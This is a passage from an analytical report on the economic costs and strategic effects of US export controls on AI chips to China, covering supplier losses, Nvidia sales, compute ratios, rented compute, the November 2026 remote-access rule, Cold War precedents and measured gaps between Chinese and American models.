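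The country's loss differs a little from Nvidia's. Foreign shareholders bear part of Nvidia's loss, and the Treasury bears another part through lower taxes. The Treasury also gives up the 25 per cent duty on chips bound for China. If Nvidia would have paid the duty out of its own price, the money would only have moved from an American company to the American government, so it should count once. If Chinese buyers would have paid it on top of the price, their orders were worth more to the country than American ones, because chips for most domestic uses are exempt from the duty. But an American company that gets a scarce chip usually values it at more than it paid, which reduces C.

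Lower profits may then lead the chipmaker to cut research and jobs. Adding these cuts to the lost revenue would count the same money twice, since revenue pays for research and wages. Research still deserves separate attention because other companies build on it, so cutting it can cost the country more than it saves the chipmaker. A lost job costs the country less if the worker soon finds another that pays as well.

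### What earlier controls cost American suppliers

The best evidence on actual losses comes from *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study that Marco Macchiavelli co-wrote and cites at CSIS. It examines what happened to American companies when the Commerce Department put one of their Chinese customers on a restricted list. Selling to a company on the strictest of these, the Entity List, requires a licence that officials usually refuse.

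They used an event study, which compares a share's return around an announcement with the return it would normally have earned. They measured how each supplier's shares moved with the wider market between 150 and 50 days before its customer's listing, then used that pattern to predict the shares' return from ten days before the listing to twenty days after it. If a share was predicted to rise by 1% but fell by 1.5%, its abnormal return was −2.5%.

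That was also the average result across 250 events that affected 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022. Nothing unusual happened in the ten days before a listing, and most of the fall came within a few days of it, so the listing probably caused it. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, which comes to about $130 billion across all 156.

A share price reflects all the profit that investors expect a company to make, discounted to the present, so the $130 billion loss already includes the profits they expect it to lose in every future year. Treating it as a yearly cost of the controls would count the same lost profits repeatedly. At a discount rate of 8%, losing $130 billion today is equivalent to losing $10.4 billion a year forever, or about $19 billion a year for ten years.

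C is also a present value, so the $130 billion is comparable to it in that respect. But the figure is a total for a decade of listings, mostly of Chinese companies in telecommunications, transport and electronic equipment, so it is weak evidence of what a ban on AI chips would cost. It also leaves out any gains to companies that weren't affected suppliers. And it is an estimate by investors, who may have marked shares down partly because they feared further controls.

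Crosignani and colleagues also followed the suppliers' accounts for three years after the first listing. They compared the suppliers with companies of similar size in the same industry that sold to China but had no listed customers. The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6%, their employment by 7.1%, and their operating profit by about a quarter of its average level.

Lost revenue overstates the seller's loss in dollars, even though profit fell by a much larger percentage than revenue, because some costs fall with sales. Suppose a company has revenue of $100 million, variable costs of $35 million, fixed costs of $43 million, and a profit of $22 million. If revenue falls by $8.6 million, costs fall by about $3 million and profit by about $5.6 million. The company loses about a quarter of its profit, but that loss is only about two-thirds of the lost revenue.

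The American suppliers didn't replace their lost customers within those three years. They gained no significant number of new ones at home, and their share of customers in allied countries did not rise. The controls also cost them sales that the law still allowed, because they ended 50 to 75% more of their relationships with Chinese companies that were on no list than comparable companies did. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers may have feared that these customers would pass goods on to listed ones, or that more controls were coming.

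The evidence on investment in the next generation of technology is less alarming. Crosignani and colleagues find no robust fall in suppliers' capital spending, which they take as a sign that the suppliers' long-term opportunities had not changed much. They did not estimate the effect on research spending, which supporters of chip sales worry about most.

### A model of losing the whole Chinese market

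ITIF's *Decoupling Risks*, published in November 2025, estimates how much research would be lost. Its largest scenario is full decoupling, in which American companies can sell no semiconductors to China, including memory, sensors, and the chips in phones and cars as well as AI chips. American companies supplied about half of the Chinese market in 2024, so ITIF estimates that they would lose $76.7 billion of revenue in the first year. Logic chips, a category much wider than AI chips, account for only $26.3 billion of this.

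ITIF assumes that research spending falls in proportion to revenue. American chip companies spent 17.7% of their revenue on research in 2024, so losing $76.7 billion in revenue would cut their research spending by about $14 billion, almost a quarter of that year's $56.2 billion total. In ITIF's narrowest scenario, the United States bars sales only to listed Chinese companies. ITIF assumes that this would cost American companies 10% of their Chinese revenue, or $7.7 billion, which would cut research spending by about $1.4 billion.

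ITIF calls the fixed percentage conservative because it thinks companies usually cut research by more than their revenue falls. Nvidia's recent growth suggests a much weaker link. Between the quarters ending in July 2025 and July 2026, its revenue rose by $49.5 billion and its research spending by $2.8 billion, or less than six cents for each extra dollar of revenue. Research spending might fall faster in a decline than it rose during growth, but Nvidia could cut its payments to shareholders long before it had to cut research. It returned about $26 billion to shareholders in the July 2026 quarter, against $7.1 billion spent on research, and another $28.1 billion in the next quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

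In the model, every lost sale is also a complete loss, which means f is zero. American companies find no new customers, and other countries' companies take over their Chinese orders. Chinese chipmakers gain only $9.1 billion of the lost American revenue, while companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan gain about $62 billion. This assumes that US controls do not apply to chips made abroad, but they do apply to advanced AI chips made there, so allied companies could not take over most of those lost sales.

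ITIF estimates that full decoupling would leave the American chip industry with over 80,000 fewer jobs and the rest of the economy with almost 500,000 fewer. The second figure comes from an estimate that each chip job supports 5.7 others. Both figures count the jobs the lost sales would have supported, without subtracting the jobs displaced workers would find elsewhere, so they are a better measure of disruption than of lasting national loss.

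### What the H20 ban cost Nvidia

On 9 April 2025, the American government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and supply orders it could no longer use. It also could not ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next.

Nvidia told investors that the H20 had no market outside China, according to AllMind AI's *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*. It had already paid to make many of these chips, and it complained that the government had allowed no grace period in which to sell them.

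Adding the write-down on unsold chips to the revenue they would have earned overstates the seller's loss, because it counts the cost of making them twice. Suppose a chip costs $4,000 to make and would sell for $12,000. If the ban comes before production, Nvidia loses the $8,000 profit. If it comes afterwards and nobody else wants the chip, Nvidia loses the $8,000 profit and the $4,000 it has already spent, or $12,000 in total. Adding a $4,000 write-down to the $12,000 of lost revenue would wrongly give $16,000. Adding the $4.5 billion charge to all the lost H20 sales would make the same mistake.

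A grace period would have avoided much of the waste, but it would also have let the chips reach China. The government could instead have warned Nvidia before the company built up the stock, though a warning might have led Chinese companies to rush their orders.

The H20 figures also show that neither of ITIF's extreme scenarios fits AI chips well. Nvidia expected to lose more revenue in one quarter than the whole industry loses in a year under ITIF's narrowest scenario. Four such quarters would total $32 billion, which is closer to the $38.4 billion that American companies lose in ITIF's 50% scenario. One quarter's forecast is a weak basis for a yearly estimate, though, and Washington agreed to license the H20 again that summer.

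Despite the ban, Nvidia's revenue rose by 65% to $215.9 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026, but it might have risen further without the ban. The cost to Nvidia depends on whether it had other buyers for what it could make.

### When refusing a customer costs little

Advocates of denial think that Nvidia can refuse some customers and still sell every chip it can supply, because demand exceeds supply. Nvidia's own statements support them. In November 2025, Jensen Huang said that "cloud GPUs are sold out" (Nvidia, 2025).

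The shortage continued in 2026. Nvidia's revenue reached $96.2 billion in the quarter to July, and it forecast $108 billion for the next quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre computing to China. Revenue in the quarter to October was $115.8 billion, according to Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*. Even without the $2.4 billion of Hopper chips it sold to China, Nvidia would have beaten its forecast by more than $5 billion. Although those sales had ended, it forecast $130 billion for the following quarter.

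Discussing the new rule on remote access the same day, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that "with demand far exceeding supply, we expect our performance to remain strong" (NDTV Profit, *'Momentum Is Real'*). Kress had good reason to reassure investors, five days after Huang's resignation. But Nvidia also raised its growth forecast for the next financial year from about 70% to 75%, partly because it expected to secure more manufacturing capacity (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). A company with too few customers would gain little from extra capacity, so the raised forecast is better evidence of a shortage than record sales are.

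If Nvidia could replace none of its Chinese customers, losing the $2.4 billion of Hopper sales would have reduced its gross profit by about $1.8 billion. That is small compared with its net income of $65.3 billion in the quarter. But Beijing was limiting purchases, so those sales don't show how much Chinese companies would buy in an open market. Suppose they bought $50 billion of chips a year, which is Huang's estimate of the Chinese AI market. Losing those sales would reduce Nvidia's annual gross profit by $37.5 billion if it could replace none of them, but by only $3.75 billion if other customers took 90% of the chips. The estimate of C therefore depends as much on f as on the size of the Chinese market.

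Nvidia still loses a little from excluding Chinese buyers when its order book is full. A queue suggests that it charges less than customers would pay. Tom's Hardware reports that the company has been honouring agreed prices although its costs have risen, and that it plans to revise its prices in the next financial year. If it raised them until the queue disappeared, Chinese bidders would push the price up for every buyer, so excluding them would reduce Nvidia's revenue. But much of the extra money would have come from American cloud companies, so the United States would lose less than Nvidia.

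### When the capacity argument stops holding

The argument fails once Nvidia can make more chips than its other customers want, which could happen because supply grows or because demand falls. A fall in demand would be expensive because by October 2026 Nvidia had promised to buy $390 billion of parts and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier. It expects $203 billion of this to come due in the financial year that begins in early 2027, and $92 billion in the year after.

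If demand fell before then, Nvidia would have to pay for much of this capacity even if it went unused. Refusing a Chinese order would then save it very little, so it would lose more than the usual 75% of the sale price. Denial therefore costs more in a slump than in a boom, so a cost estimate from 2026 may be much too low for a ban that lasts ten years.

Much of the demand also comes from a few buyers. The biggest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue in the quarter to October. Several of them are developing their own AI chips. If they moved much of their work to those chips, Nvidia might need Chinese customers to replace the lost orders.

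Falling prices, shorter waits and unsold chips would be early signs of such a change. Nvidia's inventories rose by 48% between January and July 2026, from $21.4 billion to $31.6 billion. Its quarterly sales grew almost as fast, and some of the added inventory may have been parts for its new Rubin chips, so the rise is weak evidence of a glut.

The argument can also fail for a particular product even when Nvidia as a whole is sold out. The H20 had no other market. The H200 has buyers elsewhere, but it is now two generations behind Nvidia's latest chips, and those buyers may lose interest. Stopping H200 production still helps other customers if it frees memory or factory time that newer chips need. If it frees only an old production line that nobody else wants, Nvidia loses the sale and has no other to replace it.

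The capacity argument applies to Nvidia in a boom but may not apply to its suppliers or to other exporters. The companies that Crosignani and colleagues studied lost revenue because they couldn't find new customers, which suggests that most had spare capacity. The argument is strong for advanced AI chips in 2026 but much weaker for the wider industry that ITIF modelled.

### When a control reaches too many customers

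The capacity argument also requires that the seller can keep serving its other customers. In June 2026, an American export control on foreign users led Anthropic to withdraw two models for all users for about two weeks.

Anthropic had just released Claude Mythos 5, its most powerful model, and Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards for public use. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. To be sure of complying, Anthropic suspended access for everyone, as Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports.

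The department was worried about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and the order wasn't aimed specifically at China. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), the government said a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had jailbroken Fable. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was.

On 26 June, Anthropic said that the government had allowed it to restore Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, and on 30 June it said that the department had lifted the controls entirely. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the episode lasted less than three weeks. NDTV Profit describes the shutdown as commercially costly but gives no figure. It also reports critics' argument that the order gave Chinese developers time to catch up. That effect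 was probably small, because less than three weeks is a short time to close a gap of several months, but it would have grown if the order had lasted.

Suppose a model earns $100 million a week, $30 million of it from foreign users. A ban that covers only those users costs the company at most $30 million a week. If the company can't reliably identify them, it has to cut off everyone, including American users, and loses the full $100 million. Anthropic could have used some of the idle computing power to run its older models, but it could not resell the lost access to Mythos or Fable.

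Similarly, suppliers dropped Chinese customers who were on no list. In both cases, companies gave up lawful business because they found it too hard or too risky to separate from banned business. Controls on physical chips avoid some of this cost because the seller usually knows where it is shipping them. With rented compute, however, a data centre operator has to work out who each user is and may turn away lawful customers to be safe.

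## How much computing power denial keeps from the rival

When the United States refuses to sell chips to Chinese companies, it keeps less compute from them than those chips would have provided, because the companies look for compute elsewhere. Suppose they would buy ten units of compute if sales were unrestricted, but under a ban they smuggle two and rent three abroad. The ban then keeps only five units from them. If they would have rented one of those three units even with unrestricted sales, the ban keeps six.

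How much those units matter depends on what China already has, so the fullest public estimate, which IFP published in December 2025, starts with Chinese factories.

### From Chinese output to a compute ratio

IFP estimated how many processors and how much high-bandwidth memory China could produce, and concluded that China's output of AI compute would equal 1 to 4% of American production in 2025 and 1 to 2% in 2026. American production means chips from American companies, including those TSMC makes in Taiwan. The forecast holds only if the United States and its allies maintain and strengthen their controls on chipmaking machines.

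IFP then compared how much compute each country would get from chips produced in 2026. With no American sales to China and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much as China. A Chinese share of 1 to 2% would by itself correspond to a ratio of 50 to 100. IFP's ratio is lower, probably in part because American chipmakers also supply customers in other countries.

The range from 21 to 49 comes from the choice of number format. A chip works faster when it uses fewer bits for each number, but makes larger rounding errors. Nvidia's B300 does three times as many operations a second with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. IFP measures all compute in units of a B300 working with 8-bit numbers, so a B300 counts as one unit if developers need 8 bits and as three if they can use 4.

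IFP assumes that about 70% of the American compute produced in 2026 could gain from 4-bit work. Nvidia's chips make up 63 percentage points of this, and roughly half of Google's chips make up the other seven. If that 70% triples and the other 30% stays the same, the total grows 2.4-fold (0.7 × 3 + 0.3). Huawei's chips gain nothing, because they can't calculate with 4-bit numbers. Multiplying IFP's lower figure of 21 by 2.4 therefore gives about 50, close to its upper figure. When IFP published its estimate, no developer was known to have trained a leading model with 4-bit numbers, so 21 was the better guide to training.

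IFP next added unlimited sales of the H200, assuming that Chinese buyers would spend as much as in its earlier study of Blackwell sales. The same money would buy only about 70% as much training compute in H200s. IFP also assumed that Beijing would contribute up to $15 billion in subsidies, which would not fully make up for the H200's higher cost. For comparison, it says that China gave its electric vehicle industry $45 billion in 2023.

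IFP ran nine scenarios. In those where chip supply can't expand, sales to China also shrink the American total, because Hopper and Blackwell chips compete for memory and factory capacity. They shrink the world total too, since a silicon wafer yields more compute as Blackwells than as Hoppers. The results for the two number formats are:

| American advantage in compute produced in 2026 | 8-bit numbers | 4-bit numbers |
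|---|---|---|
| No sales and no smuggling | 21-fold | 49-fold |
| Unlimited H200 sales, scenario best for the United States | 4.0-fold | 6.7-fold |
| Unlimited H200 sales, scenario worst for the United States | 1.3-fold | 2.1-fold |

IFP's summary gives a range of 6.7 to 1.2 with unlimited sales, but the lowest figure in the body is 1.3. The body also attributes both sets of results to 4-bit work. This must be a mistake, probably a missing "not", because 4-bit work favours the United States and so must produce the higher set.

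The fall from 21 to 4.0 overstates how much H200 sales would reduce the American advantage. IFP assumes no smuggling under a ban but some smuggled Blackwells if H200 sales are allowed. Part of the fall therefore comes from smuggling, which would also happen under a ban. Including smuggling in both cases would put the American advantage under a ban below 21.

The worst case also requires very large Chinese purchases. If American companies' supply stayed the same, China would have to import nearly three-quarters as much compute as the United States obtained that year to bring the ratio down to 1.3. If every unit sold to China came out of American supply, China would still have to buy about 40% of that supply. Washington has never allowed unlimited sales, and its January 2026 rule caps sales of each chip model to China at half the volume shipped to American users.

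### One year's chips and all the chips in use

IFP's ratios compare chips from a single year. Developers also use chips from earlier years, and China bought many of those legally. The ratio of all installed compute can therefore be much lower than the ratio of new compute, and policy changes affect it more slowly.

In an invented example, the United States starts the year with 100 units of installed compute and China with 15. Under a ban, the United States adds 105 units and China adds 5, so the United States adds 21 times as much as China. It ends the year with 205 units to China's 20, about ten times as much. If chip sales let China add 26 units instead, China ends the year with 41. The American advantage is then about fourfold in new compute and fivefold in installed compute. Sales have therefore reduced the advantage in new compute by about four-fifths and the advantage in installed compute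 by about half.

If the same pattern held for a second year, the advantage would be about 12-fold under the ban and 4.6-fold with sales. The effect of denial therefore grows with each year it lasts, and a ban that Washington lifts after 12 months achieves much less than one would expect from the yearly ratio.

In practice, the ratio of installed compute approaches the yearly ratio faster than in this example, because each year's chips are more powerful and more numerous than the last. IFP estimates that by the end of 2025, Blackwells made up about 65% of the combined computing power of all Hopper and Blackwell chips in the world, though Nvidia had only begun shipping them in volume that year.

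The number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. In IFP's count, the H20, which Nvidia designed for China, made up 18% of the chips but only 2% of their processing power. But processing power alone understates the H20's usefulness, because the chip has fast memory and runs some trained models cheaply. Having many H20s therefore eases a country's shortage of compute for serving users more than its shortage for training.

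ITIF estimates that China has about a quarter of the world's data-centre capacity. That estimate covers existing equipment, so it is compatible with a 21-fold American advantage in new AI chips.

### What Washington approved and what arrived

The best evidence of Chinese demand for the H200 comes from licence applications that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026. Between December 2025 and May 2026, chip companies applied to sell China 3.4 million Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security approved 879,868, or 26%, according to *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026).

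Outlook India (2026) reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The ride-hailing company Didi could buy almost 100,000, and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, about 150,000.

If all the approved chips were as powerful as an H200, they would equal about 8% of IFP's estimate of the world's Hopper and Blackwell compute at the end of 2025. The 3.4 million chips would equal about 31%. IFP rates the H200 as 32% more powerful than Huawei's 910C, China's best chip at the time, so the approved chips would match roughly 1.2 million 910Cs. That is four to six times as many as Huawei had enough memory to finish in 2025, based on SemiAnalysis's figures.

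Applications may exaggerate demand, since a seller loses little by asking for more than it expects to ship. Approvals are an even worse guide to deliveries. According to Outlook India, about ten Chinese companies had clearance by May 2026, but none had received an H200. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Mathur reports that the listed orders for Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Didi were still marked "not shipped".

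No public source gives the total number of chips that arrived. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips to China in the quarter to October, or about 80,000 chips if each cost $30,000. That is less than a tenth of the number approved. Hundreds of thousands of H200s are reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, which suggests that more were shipped, but not that more are in use.

Because Beijing was limiting purchases, an American ban on the H200 in 2026 would have kept far less computing power from China than IFP's scenarios imply. The ban would have stopped the chips that Beijing let in and any it might have let in later.

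### Chips that arrive illegally

Diversion is hard to measure because the people involved hide it. In March 2026, American prosecutors brought a case over about $2.5 billion of technology. At $30,000 per chip, that sum would buy about 83,000 chips, or fewer if it also covered servers. One case is weak evidence of the total, since prosecutors may have missed others and the charges in this one may not all be proven.

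The American investigation of Megaspeed, which began in 2024, shows how long an inquiry can take. Officials did not ask Nvidia for sales records until May 2025. The Associated Press reports that they inspected Megaspeed's sites with the Singapore police the next month, and that the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. In November 2026, Singapore confirmed that it had looked into "potential false declarations" about servers that went to Malaysia and might have gone on elsewhere. Malaysia was also investigating.

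In the same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the government had let diplomacy weaken an existing control. Enforcement is also short of money. At the July hearing, Kessler called his enforcement unit overburdened and defended a request for $215 million more, according to the congressional news site Legis1.

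Singh (2026), in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. The United States does not allow Blackwell sales to China, but the claim, even if true, would not prove smuggling. IFP had already reported that DeepSeek used Blackwells through a cloud service.

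### Compute that China rents

Renting chips was probably the larger leak by 2026. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security ruled that exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. It did not say whether this covered chips that a Chinese company only rented. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers.

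Many companies reasonably thought this was legal. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

Chinese companies may be renting a quarter of their AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to IFP estimates that Singh takes from Nikkei Asia. Renting a quarter of the total would add a third to what China has at home. If the United States had ten times as much compute as China had at home, counting the rented compute would reduce its advantage to 7.5-fold with a quarter rented, or about 6.7-fold with a third rented.

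IFP's estimate for the end of 2026 includes all of China's capacity, not only chips produced that year, so it can't be subtracted directly from the 21-fold figure. But it suggests that a policy covering only physical exports misses a large part of the compute that Chinese developers use. Some of that compute is also better than anything the January 2026 rule lets them buy.

Washington can do more about rented compute than about smuggled chips, though, because a data centre can still close a customer's account.

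### The rule of November 2026

The new rule is meant to use that control. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that the supplier knows will provide more than a set amount of compute to Chinese companies or to companies from other countries under American arms embargoes. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure used in American export rules. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 of them. The strongest Blackwell chips score about 60,000 on IFP's figures, so 200 of them reach the limit.

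The limit of 760 H200s is low by frontier standards. In June 2025, xAI's Colossus cluster had 200,000 Hopper chips, in addition to other types. A small Chinese company can still rent enough computing power for ordinary work without triggering the rule, but a laboratory can't train a frontier model within the limit.

The rule also covers several indirect arrangements:

- Data centres that pool their computing work count as one, even if they stand in different places.
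- Chips that are already abroad come under the rule if their owner starts using them for Chinese customers above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
- A licence may be necessary when a data centre serves a company from another country that is training models for a Chinese one, Holland & Knight say.
- If a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, the exporter has to treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead.

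Compute that companies use only for commercial recommender systems is exempt if they report it. These systems choose which products or videos to show a user and account for much of the AI work at online shops and social media companies. The exemption protects this business, but it also requires data centres to distinguish recommender systems from other AI work.

Chipmakers also need a licence to send advanced chips to any buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the sale. Holland & Knight add that exports to the United Arab Emirates now need a licence too, unless every company involved is approved.

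The rule took effect on 19 November, when it was published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Holland & Knight. The Associated Press wrote on 17 November that the rule had taken effect immediately, but by then the bureau had only released the text, in an announcement dated 15 November (BIS, 2026).

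Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from then, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule could therefore do little to reduce the rented share by the end of 2026. Its effect in 2027 will depend on how many licences officials grant and how honestly data centres identify their customers.

How much computing power denial keeps from the rival may also depend on the courts. The bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access, and WilmerHale notes that this support implied the bureau needed a new law. The House passed the bill, but the bureau acted before it became law. A data centre operator could now argue that the bureau has claimed a power it once asked Congress to provide.

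The bureau says the 2023 phrase "for an entity" has always covered chips that a Chinese company bought indirectly, or whose computing capacity it mainly used remotely, so part of the restriction is not new. According to Holland & Knight, the bureau advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. The implied threat may make operators drop Chinese customers before the 90-day deadline and make them reluctant to rely on the bureau's advice in future.

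### Why other suppliers matter

Refusing to sell to a rival denies it nothing if another seller can fill the order. American law already covers most foreign production of AI chips, so Washington can often restrict sales without its allies' consent. Chipmaking machines are harder to control, because ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese, and both companies also have to maintain the machines they have sold.

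Those machines could matter as much as chip sales. If weaker allied controls allowed China to produce five times as much compute, a 21-fold American advantage in new compute would fall to about fourfold, even with no American chip sales to China. That is about the same as IFP's best outcome for the United States under unlimited H200 sales, measured at 8-bit precision. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made a similar point when the committee approved the Match Act in April 2026. "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips," he said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). He overstated the case, since China does make some chips, partly with machines it already has.

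The United States faced the same problem in the Cold War. In 1949 it helped set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep military technology from the Soviet Union and its allies. The members, which included most of NATO and later Japan, agreed on lists of goods that none of them would sell to those countries. The lists included computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools, which have both civilian and military uses. CoCom had no treaty, so it depended on each government to enforce the lists on its own companies. It closed in 1994.

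*Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes CoCom's best-known failure. In 1987, American intelligence analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had unusually advanced propellers, which made them quieter and harder for NATO to track. Investigators found that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machinery in breach of CoCom's rules.

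A smuggled chipmaking machine helps a rival more than a smuggled chip does, because the machine can go on producing chips for years, while the chip adds only its own computing power. The case for allied controls is therefore stronger for the machines than for finished chips, of which a rival needs many thousands.

It's hard to tell how much CoCom achieved. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years in electronics. He had reason to rate the controls highly. Soon afterwards, the CIA reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. Philip Hanson, who wrote a leading study of Soviet purchases of Western technology, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint.

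*Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that Soviet industry's poor use of the technology it obtained may have done more than CoCom's export controls to preserve the Western lead. Chinese companies use foreign technology much better. The same leak would therefore likely help China more than it would have helped the Soviet Union, so Cold War estimates of the lead gained are a poor guide to what the same controls would achieve now.

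CoCom also had an easier task than Washington does now, because its members shared a fear of the Soviet Union and traded little with it. American allies today see China as a less direct threat and earn far more from it, so the same control costs them more and seems to protect them less. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, including Russia, and lets each one decide what to sell. The United States has therefore relied on separate deals with a few governments.

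During the Cold War, American officials kept adding to the list of banned goods, partly because civilian technology also strengthens an army. When allies enforced the rules poorly, Washington extended its controls to their companies, which caused political crises within the alliance. The November 2026 rule carries a similar risk. Holland & Knight notes that chip designers based in Israel, a close American partner, can't qualify as "authorized" under the rule, so those without separate approval face immediate disruption. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department has also said it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

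Malaysia has so far chosen to cooperate with American export controls. Its trade ministry said in November that Malaysia would not let anyone use the country to get around them, and its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. American officials need that information because they can't count the chips in Malaysian data centres on their own. But Malaysia also wants the investment Chinese customers bring, and the stricter the controls become, the more it will cost Malaysia to help enforce them.

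## What a gap in computing power is worth

Keeping compute from China helps the United States only if it makes Chinese AI models weaker and if weaker models leave China less able to do harm. Either condition might not hold. IFP estimated that under a ban without leaks, the United States would have at least 21 times as much newly made compute as China, yet most estimates from 2026 place the best Chinese models only four to eight months behind the best American ones.

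### How far behind the models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one index of what a model can do. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. Converting index points into months is imprecise. The four-month lag equals eight points, which Epoch AI compares to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart.

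The gap between open and closed models also differs from the gap between China and the United States. Alibaba keeps the weights of some Qwen models private, and OpenAI and Google have published the weights of some smaller models. In spring 2026 this mattered little, because Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Beijing company Moonshot, outscored Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus. If the leading Chinese developer stopped publishing its best model, the open–closed gap would make China look further behind than it was.

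The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares the two countries' models directly. In spring 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine sets of problems in five subjects, including mathematics, software and cyberattacks. It combined the results with a method from school testing called item response theory, which estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A model of ability θ (the Greek letter theta) solves a task of difficulty b with probability

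p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − θ))

CAISI then rescales ability so that 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as good on any task. Where GPT-5.5 succeeds 80% of the time, V4 Pro should succeed about 22% of the time. On an easier task that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, V4 Pro should succeed about 88% of the time.

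Easy tests therefore hide much of the difference. On one set of mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on rewriting programs in another computer language they scored 44% and 78%. This is one reason headlines disagree about how far China is behind. In October 2026 a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the best Chinese model 3% behind on the LiveBench test, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). By late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best American one scored 65, as Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports. Newer American models explain some of the change, but a percentage gap on one test can't be compared with a percentage gap on another.

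The choice of tests matters just as much. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, but CAISI put the gap at eight months. CAISI's figure is more reliable because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and developers could not have practised on two of them. The newsletter Interconnects objects that a few unusual tests have a large effect on CAISI's total, and that CAISI and Epoch AI run every model in a simple standard setup, without the programming tools that developers train their models to use.

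CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) later tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with older American models on cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has a more recent cyber estimate.

| Source | Models and subject | Lag |
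|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models, all subjects | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all subjects | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

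AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models through most of 2025, so the gap in cyber skills seems to have narrowed, then either stopped narrowing or widened again.

### Why a big gap in chips becomes a small gap in models

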